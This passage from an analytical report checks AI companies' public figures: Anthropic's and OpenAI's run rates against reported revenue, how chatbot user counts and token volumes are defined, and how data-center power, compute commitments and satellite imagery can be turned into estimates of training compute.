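The uncertain date in May is enough to explain the 5% gap in the second quarter, so the gap need not mean that Anthropic exaggerated. If its run rate passed $47 billion on 1 May, the run rates imply second-quarter revenue of $12.8 billion. If that happened just before the announcement at the end of the month, they imply $11.5 billion, almost exactly the revenue in Anthropic's filing. The assumption of smooth growth matters less, since joining the run rates with straight lines instead of curves raises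 the first-quarter estimate to $4.9 billion and the second-quarter estimate to $12.3 billion.

Some of the inputs are also lower limits. Anthropic said it had "surpassed" $30 billion and "crossed" $47 billion, so the true values on the announcement days were probably a little higher, and correcting for this would raise the estimates slightly.

Because of these uncertainties, the check would miss an exaggeration of a few percent in a single announcement, but it would catch a large one. The $30 billion figure is the one Ed Zitron doubted. If the true figure had been $25 billion, first-quarter revenue should have been about $4.3 billion. Anthropic recorded 10% more than that, so the accounts support $30 billion.

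The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* describes a quicker test, which multiplies second-quarter revenue by four. The result, $46 billion, is close to the $47 billion run rate announced in May because that announcement happened to fall near the middle of the quarter. Multiplying first-quarter revenue by four gives $18.9 billion, well above the run rate announced in February and well below the one announced in April, even though all three figures are consistent.

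### Quarterly figures beside annualized ones

The November filings gave Anthropic's revenue as $17 billion for the third quarter and $81 billion as a yearly run rate. Multiplying the quarterly figure by four to put both in the same units gives $67.8 billion, which leaves a gap of about $13 billion. Ehsan attributes this gap to the different periods that the figures cover, and the other run rates support his explanation. Those for July and September imply that Anthropic was earning about $68 billion a year in mid-August, the middle of the quarter, so the gap reflects growth between August and October.

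Comparing a run rate with the last full year of accounts produces an even larger gap. When Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its S-1 in June 2026, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) predicted that the difference between the run rate and audited revenue would probably be the most discussed line in the document. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, and its run rate at the time of the filing was $47 billion. This tenfold difference reflects real growth, since Anthropic earned revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at about ten times its 2025 pace.

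Quarterly growth rates can also mislead, because they mix new growth with growth from the quarter before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. But Anthropic's annualised revenue had already reached about $60 billion by 30 June, compared with an average of about $46 billion over the second quarter. If revenue had stopped growing that day, the third quarter would still have brought in about $15 billion, 30% more than the second. So well over half of the 47% rise came from growth before July.

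The run rates show the slowdown more clearly. They rose only 9% over August and September combined, then 14% in October alone. A forecaster who used only quarterly accounts would see a milder slowdown than the one that occurred and would not see the recovery until 2027.

October may have been unusual, though. Anthropic cautions in the filing that run-rate revenue can vary with holiday usage and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. According to Rijo, the filing already had a blank for the run rate as of 31 October before Anthropic supplied the number, which suggests that the company didn't choose October because it was a strong month. But this is only modest evidence, because Anthropic presumably had a good idea of the number by 2 November.

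Even accurate accounts don't establish how fast a company will grow, so they also allow a wide range of revenue forecasts. In late October, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) projected Anthropic's revenue for the following year in two ways in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Carrying the third quarter's slowdown forward gave about $82 billion, while the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the filing gave $193 billion. The first projection looks too low given the run rate published two weeks later. Anthropic was already earning at about $81 billion a year in October, so it would have to stop growing almost at once to match that projection.

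### OpenAI's reported quarters

OpenAI has not filed public accounts, so its run rates, which come from press reports, can only be checked against other press reports. Those reports put its revenue at $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and about $10 billion in the third, an increase of nearly 50%.

At that pace, revenue would grow about 14% a month. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives an annual rate of $40 billion for mid-August. Another month of growth raises that to a little over $45 billion for mid-September, the middle of the period that an end-of-September run rate would cover. The reported run rate was close to $50 billion, roughly 10% higher.

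Growth probably sped up during the quarter, since Friar described a 70% rise in the run rate, while revenue rose 50% from the previous quarter. If the run rate climbed smoothly from $29.4 billion to $50 billion, and if it lags by two weeks as Anthropic's does, third-quarter revenue should have been $10.6 billion. An ending run rate of $48 billion, which also fits "approaching $50 billion", would imply $10.2 billion. Both estimates are close to the reported $10 billion, given how heavily the press rounded the figures.

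A run rate of $70 billion is also inconsistent with the quarter's revenue. If the run rate had grown 70% to reach that level, OpenAI would have taken in almost $15 billion over the quarter, 50% more than it reportedly did. Quarterly revenue therefore confirms that the $70 billion reported in September was not a run rate under OpenAI's own accounting method. Nobody could have checked this when the report came out, because the quarter had not yet ended.

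The second quarter fits slightly less well. If the annual run rate had grown smoothly from $25 billion at the end of February to $29.4 billion at the end of June, second-quarter revenue would have been $7.0 billion, about 5% more than the reported $6.7 billion. The loss of the Azure share around April would have lowered revenue partway through the period. OpenAI's annual run rate of $24 billion in early April also suggests that revenue may have dipped before rising again, which an estimate based on smooth growth would miss.

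These results are weaker evidence than Anthropic's because the run rates and the quarterly revenue may have reached reporters through the same investors or documents, so an error could appear in both. If OpenAI goes public, its filing will show whether the reported quarters were right.

### Did run rates exaggerate in 2025?

In 2025, Zitron argued more broadly that run rates exaggerated what AI companies earned, and he tried to reconstruct Anthropic's actual revenue. Anthropic has now filed its revenue for the first half of 2025, which was $1.16 billion according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

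Two public figures allow a rough estimate of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2025. In February 2026, the company said that its run rate was $14 billion and had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years, so it was at most $1.4 billion a year earlier. According to The Next Web, it was $4 billion in July 2025. If growth was smooth between those points, revenue for the half-year was between $1.1 billion and $1.2 billion after the two-week correction, depending on the day in July to which the $4 billion applies. The filed figure is within that range.

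Zitron was right about the impression run rates can give. Someone who heard "$4 billion" in July 2025 and took it for a year's revenue would have been badly misled. Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $197 million in the last quarter of 2024. Unless revenue was higher in the third quarter of 2024 than in the fourth, which is very unlikely for a company growing so quickly, the total for the twelve months to June 2025 was less than $1.6 billion, and the run rate was at least two and a half times that.

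The accounts don't support the suspicion that the run rates were inflated. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, or $5.5 billion annualized, so within weeks the company was earning faster than the $4 billion run rate indicated. Reconstructing past revenue from run rates is sound, and the results agree with the filing. People were misled because they treated a run rate as revenue already earned.

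### What the filing leaves open

Both sets of figures in this check come from Anthropic, and probably from the same billing records, so comparing them can show whether the company announced more than it later recorded, but not whether the records are right. The accounts for 2026 so far are unaudited. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes that the $81 billion run rate relies on internal data that no outside party has verified, and Anthropic cautions that actual revenue may differ materially from it.

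Both sides of the comparison also count sales through cloud providers gross. Net accounting would lower both by similar percentages, and they would match just as well, so their agreement isn't evidence that gross revenue is the right measure.

Some of the recorded revenue may not last. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. These were real sales, but Anthropic would lose the income if it cut those customers off, and a run rate that multiplies a month's revenue by 12 or 13 assumes they stay for a year. Comparing run rates with published accounts can't reveal this problem, because both can include the same payments.

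Two companies are a small sample, and only one of them has filed accounts. Anthropic was also an unusually favourable case for much of 2026, because it was preparing to sell shares and its managers knew that investors could soon compare every announcement with the accounts. A private company with no plans to go public has less reason to be careful, so Anthropic's record is weak evidence of how accurate such a company's run rates are.

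## What do user counts and usage figures measure?

User counts, unlike recognized revenue, follow no accounting standard. A company can observe accounts, devices and browsers but not distinct people, and it rarely explains how it turns that data into a user count.

OpenAI said in its latest count, given at a press briefing around the start of December 2026, that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly active users, more than 100 million of them paying (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg). Google updates the count for its chatbot, Gemini, with its quarterly results. October's press release refers to "one billion users", while the accompanying presentation specifies monthly active users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Meta last gave a total for its assistant, Meta AI, in May 2025, and Anthropic has never published one for Claude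 (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*). Meta's newest figure is that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada have set up accounts for Muse, an AI agent launched in August 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

| Product | Latest figure | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | more than 1.2 billion | early December 2026 | weekly active users |
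| Gemini app | more than 1 billion | 28 October 2026 | monthly active users |
| AI Mode in Google Search | more than 1 billion | 22 July 2026 | monthly active users |
| AI Overviews in Google Search | more than 2.5 billion | September 2026 | "users" |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | May 2025 | monthly users |
| Muse | more than 10 million | 21 October 2026 | people with accounts, US and Canada |
| Claude | none published | | |

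AI Mode is a conversational version of Google Search, and AI Overviews are the summaries Google places above ordinary search results. Pichai (2026) gave the AI Mode figure in *Q2 2026 earnings call* without defining "active". The AI Overviews figure comes from a marketing page, SimpleTiger's *The AI Search Report* (2026), so it deserves less trust than the others.

Anthropic reports customers instead of users. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's S-1 lists 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000. In August, the *Financial Times* had reported 6,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year, a figure highlighted in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). Either the number nearly doubled within months or the two counts measure spending differently, for example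 because one annualizes a single month's bill. Neither count can be converted into a number of users, since one customer may be a company with thousands of employees.

### How fast did ChatGPT grow in autumn 2026?

ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users in August, according to The News in Data, and by late September OpenAI was citing its "collective" 1.2 billion. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said in early November that ChatGPT had gone "from one billion to 1.2 in just the last two months". A month later the figure was still "more than 1.2 billion".

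If the September figure covered only ChatGPT, then ChatGPT gained 200 million users in about six weeks and perhaps very few in the next two months. If "collective" included other OpenAI products, ChatGPT alone may not have reached 1.2 billion until October or November, which fits Fry's remark better. A 20% rise every six weeks would multiply users by almost five over a year, and a 20% rise every two months would multiply them by three. Between February, when OpenAI announced 900 million, and December, users grew at a rate of only about 1.5 times a year. The longer period gives the safer estimate, as it did for run rates.

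Paying users seem to have grown faster than weekly users. In February OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. If December's figure of 100 million covers the same two groups, paying users rose by about 70% while weekly users rose by a third. Paying users are also harder to miscount because each has a billing record, although an employer can pay for accounts that its staff never open.

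### From accounts to people

Someone with a personal account and a work account counts twice unless the company matches the two. Scripts can also run accounts that no person uses, and social media companies have had to correct their counts because of such errors. But a family that shares one login counts as a single user.

ChatGPT also works without an account, and OpenAI can recognize logged-out visitors only by their browser or device. Someone who uses it logged out on both a phone and a laptop may therefore be counted twice. If OpenAI leaves out logged-out use, its total will be too low instead. When OpenAI announced 1.2 billion users, it didn't explain whether it counts logged-out visitors.

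The time window and the choice of product can matter much more than any of this. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, over four weeks, 100 people use a chatbot every day, 150 use it once a week, and 200 use it only once, spread evenly over the period. Of the daily users, 30 pay for a subscription and 40 have a second account for work. Scripts run another 20 accounts. The local search engine places AI summaries above its results, and 800 people, including all the chatbot users, see at least one.

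| Definition | Count |
|---|---|
| People who pay for the chatbot | 30 |
| People who use the chatbot on an average day | about 129 |
| People who use the chatbot in a week | 300 |
| People who use the chatbot in four weeks | 450 |
| Chatbot accounts active in four weeks | 510 |
| People who use the chatbot or see an AI summary in four weeks | 800 |

Second accounts and scripts add 13% to the four-week count. Switching from a weekly to a four-week count adds 50%, and including the summaries adds another 78%, although nobody in the town has changed their habits.

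### AI inside products people already use

Google's numbers contain a jump like the last one in the example. Battelle (2026) writes in *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* that more than a billion people started using AI Mode "almost overnight" after Google added it to its main search service. Pichai describes a slower rise since AI Mode expanded worldwide in October 2025. On either account, many of these people probably came to Google to search, as they always had, and did not choose an AI product over its rivals.

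*Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) reports that Google has since combined AI Mode and AI Overviews into one search experience, and that ordinary Search is becoming part of the same product. As that happens, the number of AI Mode users will approach the number of people who use Google.

Meta AI reached a billion monthly users 20 months after its launch, while ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users. But Meta AI is available inside WhatsApp and Instagram, and Meta's apps have 3.64 billion daily users between them. Muse's 10 million accounts after about two months in two countries are a better measure of deliberate choice, though they include people who signed up and never came back. Regulatory filings can also leave it unclear how many people chose to use a product. SpaceX's S-1 reports 117 million monthly users for xAI's chatbot, Grok, but doesn't explain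 how the company counts use inside the social network X.

Epoch AI's main chart uses each company's flagship chatbot and leaves out products such as AI Overviews. This is the better choice for comparing companies, but the chart still places weekly counts for some companies beside monthly counts for others.

### Tokens processed

Companies also report how many tokens their models read and write. Google's API, which other businesses' software uses to reach its models, processed 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later. Token volume more than quadrupled while the Gemini app's monthly users rose 54%. The two figures cover different activity, since Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) specifies that the 7 billion came from "direct API use".

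Token volume can grow without any new users because models now generate more tokens per request. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If it writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token reply, it produces 26 times as many tokens as a model that writes only the reply. The reasoning may or may not improve the answer.

Agents raise the count faster still, because an agent usually rereads its earlier work at every step. Suppose it starts with c tokens of instructions and each step adds k tokens to the record. Over n steps it reads:

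tokens read = n × c + k × n × (n − 1) / 2

An agent that starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, adds 1,000 per step and rereads everything at each step will read about 1.3 million tokens over 50 steps. Over 100 steps it will read about 5.2 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the count. Developers can store earlier text to make rereading cheaper, but the reported volume may still include it. An agent that repeats the same actions for 100 steps and fails adds as many tokens as one that succeeds in the same number of steps.

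Automatic summaries add tokens that users didn't request. A search engine that writes one for every query uses tokens even when the reader scrolls past it.

Better products can also lower the token count. Anthropic states in its S-1 that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If some of that saving came from using fewer tokens per task, customers could get the same work done while the token count fell. Large customers can also move the total. Pichai said in July that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. Token volume reflects customers' demand for computing work more closely than a user count does, but it is a poor measure of how many people benefit or by how much.

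### App and web panels

Measurement firms estimate use from samples of devices or from web traffic, then scale the results up. Their main advantage is applying one method to every product. Sensor Tower estimated that in May 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Google announced 900 million for Gemini that month, 36% more than Sensor Tower's estimate. The difference doesn't establish that Google exaggerated, because Google may count people who reach Gemini in ways Sensor Tower can't measure.

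For ChatGPT, the two sources are at least consistent. OpenAI's weekly count was between 900 million and 1 billion in May, which is lower than Sensor Tower's monthly estimate, as a weekly count should be. The two figures imply that 80% to 90% of ChatGPT's monthly users use it in any given week. That share is high, so Sensor Tower may be missing some occasional users, or OpenAI may be counting some people twice. Sensor Tower also reported in June that ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly app users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*.

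Comparing panel estimates with company counts can produce false conclusions. SimpleTiger lists ChatGPT at more than 1 billion monthly users and Gemini at 950 million, and concludes that Gemini has closed the gap. The ChatGPT figure matches Sensor Tower's June estimate, while the Gemini figure is Google's own. ChatGPT was well ahead of Gemini in Sensor Tower's estimates for May.

It also leads in other outside estimates. Fortune (2026) reports app market shares from the data firm Apptopia, and Rijo gives Comscore's estimates of the share of Americans' prompts that goes to each of seven assistants. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts weekly use in the United States.

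| Estimate | ChatGPT | Gemini | ChatGPT divided by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apptopia, share of app market, early 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | 1.8 |
| Sensor Tower, monthly users, May 2026 | 1.1 billion | 662 million | 1.7 |
| Comscore, share of US prompts, June 2026 | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
| EMARKETER, share of US internet users each week, 2026 | 30% | 21.8% | 1.4 |

These figures measure different things, and Comscore disclosed neither its panel sizes nor its margins of error. Still, they all put ChatGPT at 1.4 to 1.8 times Gemini's level. The companies' headline counts of 1.2 billion and 1 billion are much closer, partly because Google counts users over a month and OpenAI over a week. The panels also show Gemini gaining, from only 17% of American prompts in January, when ChatGPT had 70%. ChatGPT's user count grew over the same period, even though its share fell.

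EMARKETER's figures are forecasts, not survey results. A survey of a representative sample would avoid duplicate accounts by counting people instead of logins. But its accuracy would depend on whether respondents remember their usage and recognize the AI inside a search page. A national survey also can't confirm a company's worldwide total unless the company breaks it down by country.

Web traffic covers only a small part of AI use. Graphite's *Five Percent* puts 83% of use in mobile apps, or 75% in the United States. Panels also miss API use, which supplies about 45% of Anthropic's revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). Even estimates of the same product can differ widely. Similarweb put Claude's mobile app at 157 million monthly users in August 2026, while Sensor Tower had put Claude at 245 million three months earlier, perhaps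 because Similarweb's figure left out the website. Similarweb's retention figure may be more informative than either total. The share of new claude.ai users still active after six months rose from 25% to 45%, so the growth wasn't only people trying Claude once.

The Ramp AI Index tracks business use through billing data from 70,000 companies that use Ramp's credit cards. Payments are stronger evidence than a company's claim to use AI, but companies that choose Ramp may not resemble businesses in general. Card payments also don't show how many employees use a product.

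### Studies of what people do with chatbots

In a 2025 working paper, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard examined 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. Tech Digest reports that people were looking for information in 24% of conversations in July 2025, up from 14% a year earlier. Information-seeking, practical guidance and writing together made up 77% of use. The conversations came from logged-in consumer accounts, as Graphite notes, so the results don't cover logged-out use or work done through business accounts and the API.

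The study is good evidence about what consumers do with ChatGPT, but not an independent check on how many of them there are, because the sample came from OpenAI's own records. Combining its categories with volume figures helps test claims about search. Ahrefs estimates that in 2025 ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day and Google 13.7 billion searches. ChatGPT therefore had 18% of Google's volume if every message counts as a search, but about 4% if only the 24% of messages in which users sought information count.

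Fry put ChatGPT's "search-like queries" at roughly a fifth of Google's volume in November 2026. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and that traffic data give a different result. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI did not explain how it compared the two companies' volumes. Much of the fivefold rise from 4% to 20% could come from the change in definition, although ChatGPT has certainly grown since 2025.

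Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude use and analysed the aggregate results. This let the groups choose their questions, but they still relied on Anthropic to collect the data.

### What user counts can tell a forecaster

User counts measure reach. They can help estimate how many people might pay for AI or see advertisements beside it, and they track diffusion, the spread of existing technology. The most useful series counts users of one company's product over the same length of time, such as a week, in every report. Messages per user measure how heavily people use the product, which a total user count does not. According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and handled more than 3 billion messages a day, or about 30 messages per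 user each week.

The number of people online also limits how far user counts can grow. Roughly 6 billion people use the internet, and ChatGPT already reaches about a fifth of them each week. If its user count kept growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, it would pass 6 billion in about four years. Growth has to slow before then even if the models keep improving, so a flat user count would not be a sign that AI progress had stalled.

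The counts are even weaker evidence of how difficult the work is. Someone who asks for a recipe and someone whose agent writes software all day each count as one user. Many users also don't have access to a company's best models. Free Gemini accounts have had only Flash-Lite since 9 October 2026, when Google removed the Flash and Pro models from them. Google initially restricted Gemini 4 Carbon, which Pichai called its strongest frontier model, to a group of trusted cyber defenders, so its release added almost nothing to the billion users.

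Even paying customers often choose an older or cheaper model. In July 2026, Fable 5 accounted for 8% of spending on Anthropic's models in Ramp's data, compared with 28% for Opus 4.8. Willison thinks Fable's price is the reason. A forecaster who judged Anthropic's progress by what most customers used would have been assessing a model that Anthropic had already surpassed.

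## How far can claims about computing power be checked?

Data centers are easier to check than user counts because they are large buildings that need permits, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Outsiders can count a data center's cooling fans in satellite images and estimate how much computing equipment it could support. But many announcements about computing power aren't about working data centers, and even a good estimate of a data center's capacity doesn't show how much of it was used to train a particular model.

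Companies use the same units, gigawatts or dollars, for capacity at very different stages:

| Stage | What exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | an announcement or preliminary agreement | the 10 gigawatts that Nvidia and OpenAI announced in 2025 |
| Contracted | a signed agreement, sometimes with a right to cancel | Anthropic's $110 billion agreement with Amazon |
| Built | a building with power and cooling | a finished hall waiting for its chips |
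| Operating | working chips | Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center in Memphis |

A data center can be ready months before its chips are running. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers, warns of a lag between the two dates in *xAI's Colossus 2*.

The company that owns the chips may also not be the one that uses them. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, owns the chips in Colossus 1, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's capacity, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who adds SpaceX's chips to Anthropic's computing power will count Colossus 1 twice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) avoids this by assigning computing power to the developer that uses it. Its estimates cover all of the developer's uses, including research, training and serving customers, so a single training run accounts for only part of the total.

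### From one gigawatt to a training run

Forecasting AI progress from training compute requires a number of arithmetic operations, not gigawatts. Suppose a company announces a one-gigawatt data center and trains a single model on all of it for 100 days.

Some of a site's power goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. To allow for this, Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the total by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. Dividing 1,000 megawatts by 1.4 leaves about 714 megawatts for computing equipment, which Epoch calls IT power.

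The next step is to divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking around it. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 1 in September 2024 were 100,000 H100s and 139 megawatts of IT power, or 1.39 kilowatts per chip. Newer chips do more work per watt. xAI's second Memphis site uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the figures for it in Epoch's *Colossus 2* work out to about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 714 megawatts supports about 840,000 H100-equivalents.

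Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* uses a similar rate. It converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 890,000 per gigawatt.

An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch believes most frontier training runs use. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Utilization is the share of the maximum speed that they actually achieve, and 30% is a reasonable assumption. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so:

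training compute = H100-equivalents × maximum speed × utilization × time

= 840,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.3 × 8,640,000 ≈ 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about 200 times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption while keeping the others the same.

| Changed assumption | H100-equivalents | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
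| None | 840,000 | 4.3 × 10^27 |
| Overhead of 1.2 instead of 1.4 | 980,000 | 5.0 × 10^27 |
| "One gigawatt" refers to IT power only | 1,180,000 | 6.0 × 10^27 |
| H100s instead of Blackwell chips | 510,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| Utilization of 40% | 840,000 | 5.7 × 10^27 |
| Utilization of 17% | 840,000 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| 16-bit numbers, which halve the maximum speed | 840,000 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| The run uses a quarter of the site | 210,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

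These errors multiply. A site full of H100s that uses a quarter of its capacity for the run at 17% utilization would produce 3.7 × 10^26 operations. If the gigawatt refers to IT power and the company uses the whole site at 40% utilization, the result is 8.0 × 10^27, more than 20 times as many. Outsiders can often learn the type of chip and what the gigawatt refers to. Usually only the company knows the utilization and the share of the site used for the run, and that share can change the estimate more than anything else in the table.

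### What has Anthropic committed to?

Dollar figures for computing power are even harder to interpret. In autumn 2026, reporters variously put Anthropic's commitments to future computing at $441 billion, $518 billion or roughly $800 billion. They had to calculate the total themselves because Anthropic had left it blank in its S-1.

The $518 billion came first, from a confidential draft of the prospectus. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report, lists agreements with six partners:

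| Partner | Amount in the draft | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | about $161.2 billion | largely not |
| Google | at least $111.1 billion | must pay regardless of use |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | must pay regardless of use |
| xAI | up to $84.5 billion | largely, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | at least $31.4 billion | only if Microsoft breaches the agreement |
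| AMD | more than $20 billion | not stated |

These amounts add up to $518.2 billion. Anthropic described the total as a minimum, but it includes the xAI deals at their maximum value. Without xAI and AMD, the total is $413.7 billion, or 80% of the full amount. Anthropic told investors that the same share was money it could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use.

Tully's $441 billion figure counts only the commitments Anthropic could not cancel, which made up 70% of the $630 billion in seven contracts in the public S-1. That is why it is lower than Reuters' figure, even though Anthropic had promised more money by then. Firm commitments rose from $414 billion in the draft to $441 billion in the S-1, and the total rose from $518 billion to $630 billion. New and larger deals explain about half of the increase in the total. Between the two documents, the Microsoft minimum rose to $44.9 billion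 and the maximum for SpaceX, xAI's parent, rose to $120.5 billion.

Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion appears to include almost all of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), on 30 June Anthropic had $265.6 billion in minimum purchases and $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started. Agreements after that date added about $245 billion. These amounts total about $832 billion, but some categories overlap, so a total near $800 billion is plausible.

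Other articles included different commitments in their totals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives at least $475 billion for cloud services and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, starts from $417 billion and adds an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on Google's own AI chips (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic left this estimate out of its table of obligations. Forlini also dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which must be a mistake, because purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to only about $105 billion at that time.

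Anthropic gave its own total on 2 November, which Rijo reports as $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later the company raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

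The payment dates matter more to a forecaster than the total. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year at that rate. Its signed contracts total $900.9 billion, which is 23 times that annual figure, but the payments due over the next year are only 1.8 times it. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending has recently grown fourfold a year. The contracts therefore don't guarantee that this growth will continue, although Anthropic can also rent capacity at short notice, as it did in the third quarter.

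A duty to pay also doesn't guarantee that the computing power will arrive on time. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that cloud providers receive the money only as they deliver the capacity. Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft agreement that Microsoft fails to deliver. In late October, Microsoft told investors that some of the chips it rents from other companies were running late.

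These dollars also can't be converted into chips at a fixed rate. Some of Anthropic's agreements for power and buildings last 20 years, while its Broadcom equipment leases last five. Part of the total therefore pays for buildings that will outlast several generations of chips, and nobody knows how fast the later generations will be.

### Checking a data center from outside

Epoch AI starts by finding a data center through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images. A modern AI data center differs from a warehouse in its combination of large cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators and, usually, a nearby electrical substation.

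Free, low-resolution satellite images are enough to date the clearing of the land and the completion of the roofs. Epoch then buys sharper images, in which a pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, to identify the type of cooling unit and count the fans. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many of them can run:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

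The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow equivalent to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

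Permits can also reveal a site's planned power supply. Operators normally need an air quality permit for diesel generators, and the application lists their number and size. Backup generators often match the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI data centers they increasingly cover only part of it. Substations and grid operators' announcements give another estimate of the site's power, unless the site generates its own. Permits describe plans, so Epoch compares them with recent images of what the company has built.

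To convert a data center's power into computing capacity, Epoch needs to know which chips it contains. If the operator hasn't disclosed them, Epoch looks at which chips the owner was buying and assumes the owner installed them about three months later.

Several independent estimates are better than one. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. It expects 80% of the IT power estimates in its database to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at one gigawatt, that range is about 0.7 to 1.4 gigawatts. The method can therefore expose a claim that is three times too high, but not one that is 20% too high.

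Estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment can produce large errors. Epoch first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside. Epoch's database covers only an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

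Experts working from similar evidence can disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI lists Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic as the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. Such disputes are hard to settle because SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. Epoch publishes its method, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the satellite images.

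Chip sales provide another check. Nvidia, Broadcom and other suppliers report revenue to their shareholders, and Epoch combines these reports with analysts' estimates to work out how many chips the suppliers sold. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the world total in January 2026 as more than 15 million. OpenAI's 1.7 million would be about 11% of that, which is plausible. If the developers' claims together exceeded the number of chips sold, at least one claim would be wrong. But sales records don't show where a chip went or whether anyone has switched it on. The estimates are also considerably uncertain, even for one company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google's TPUs are equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

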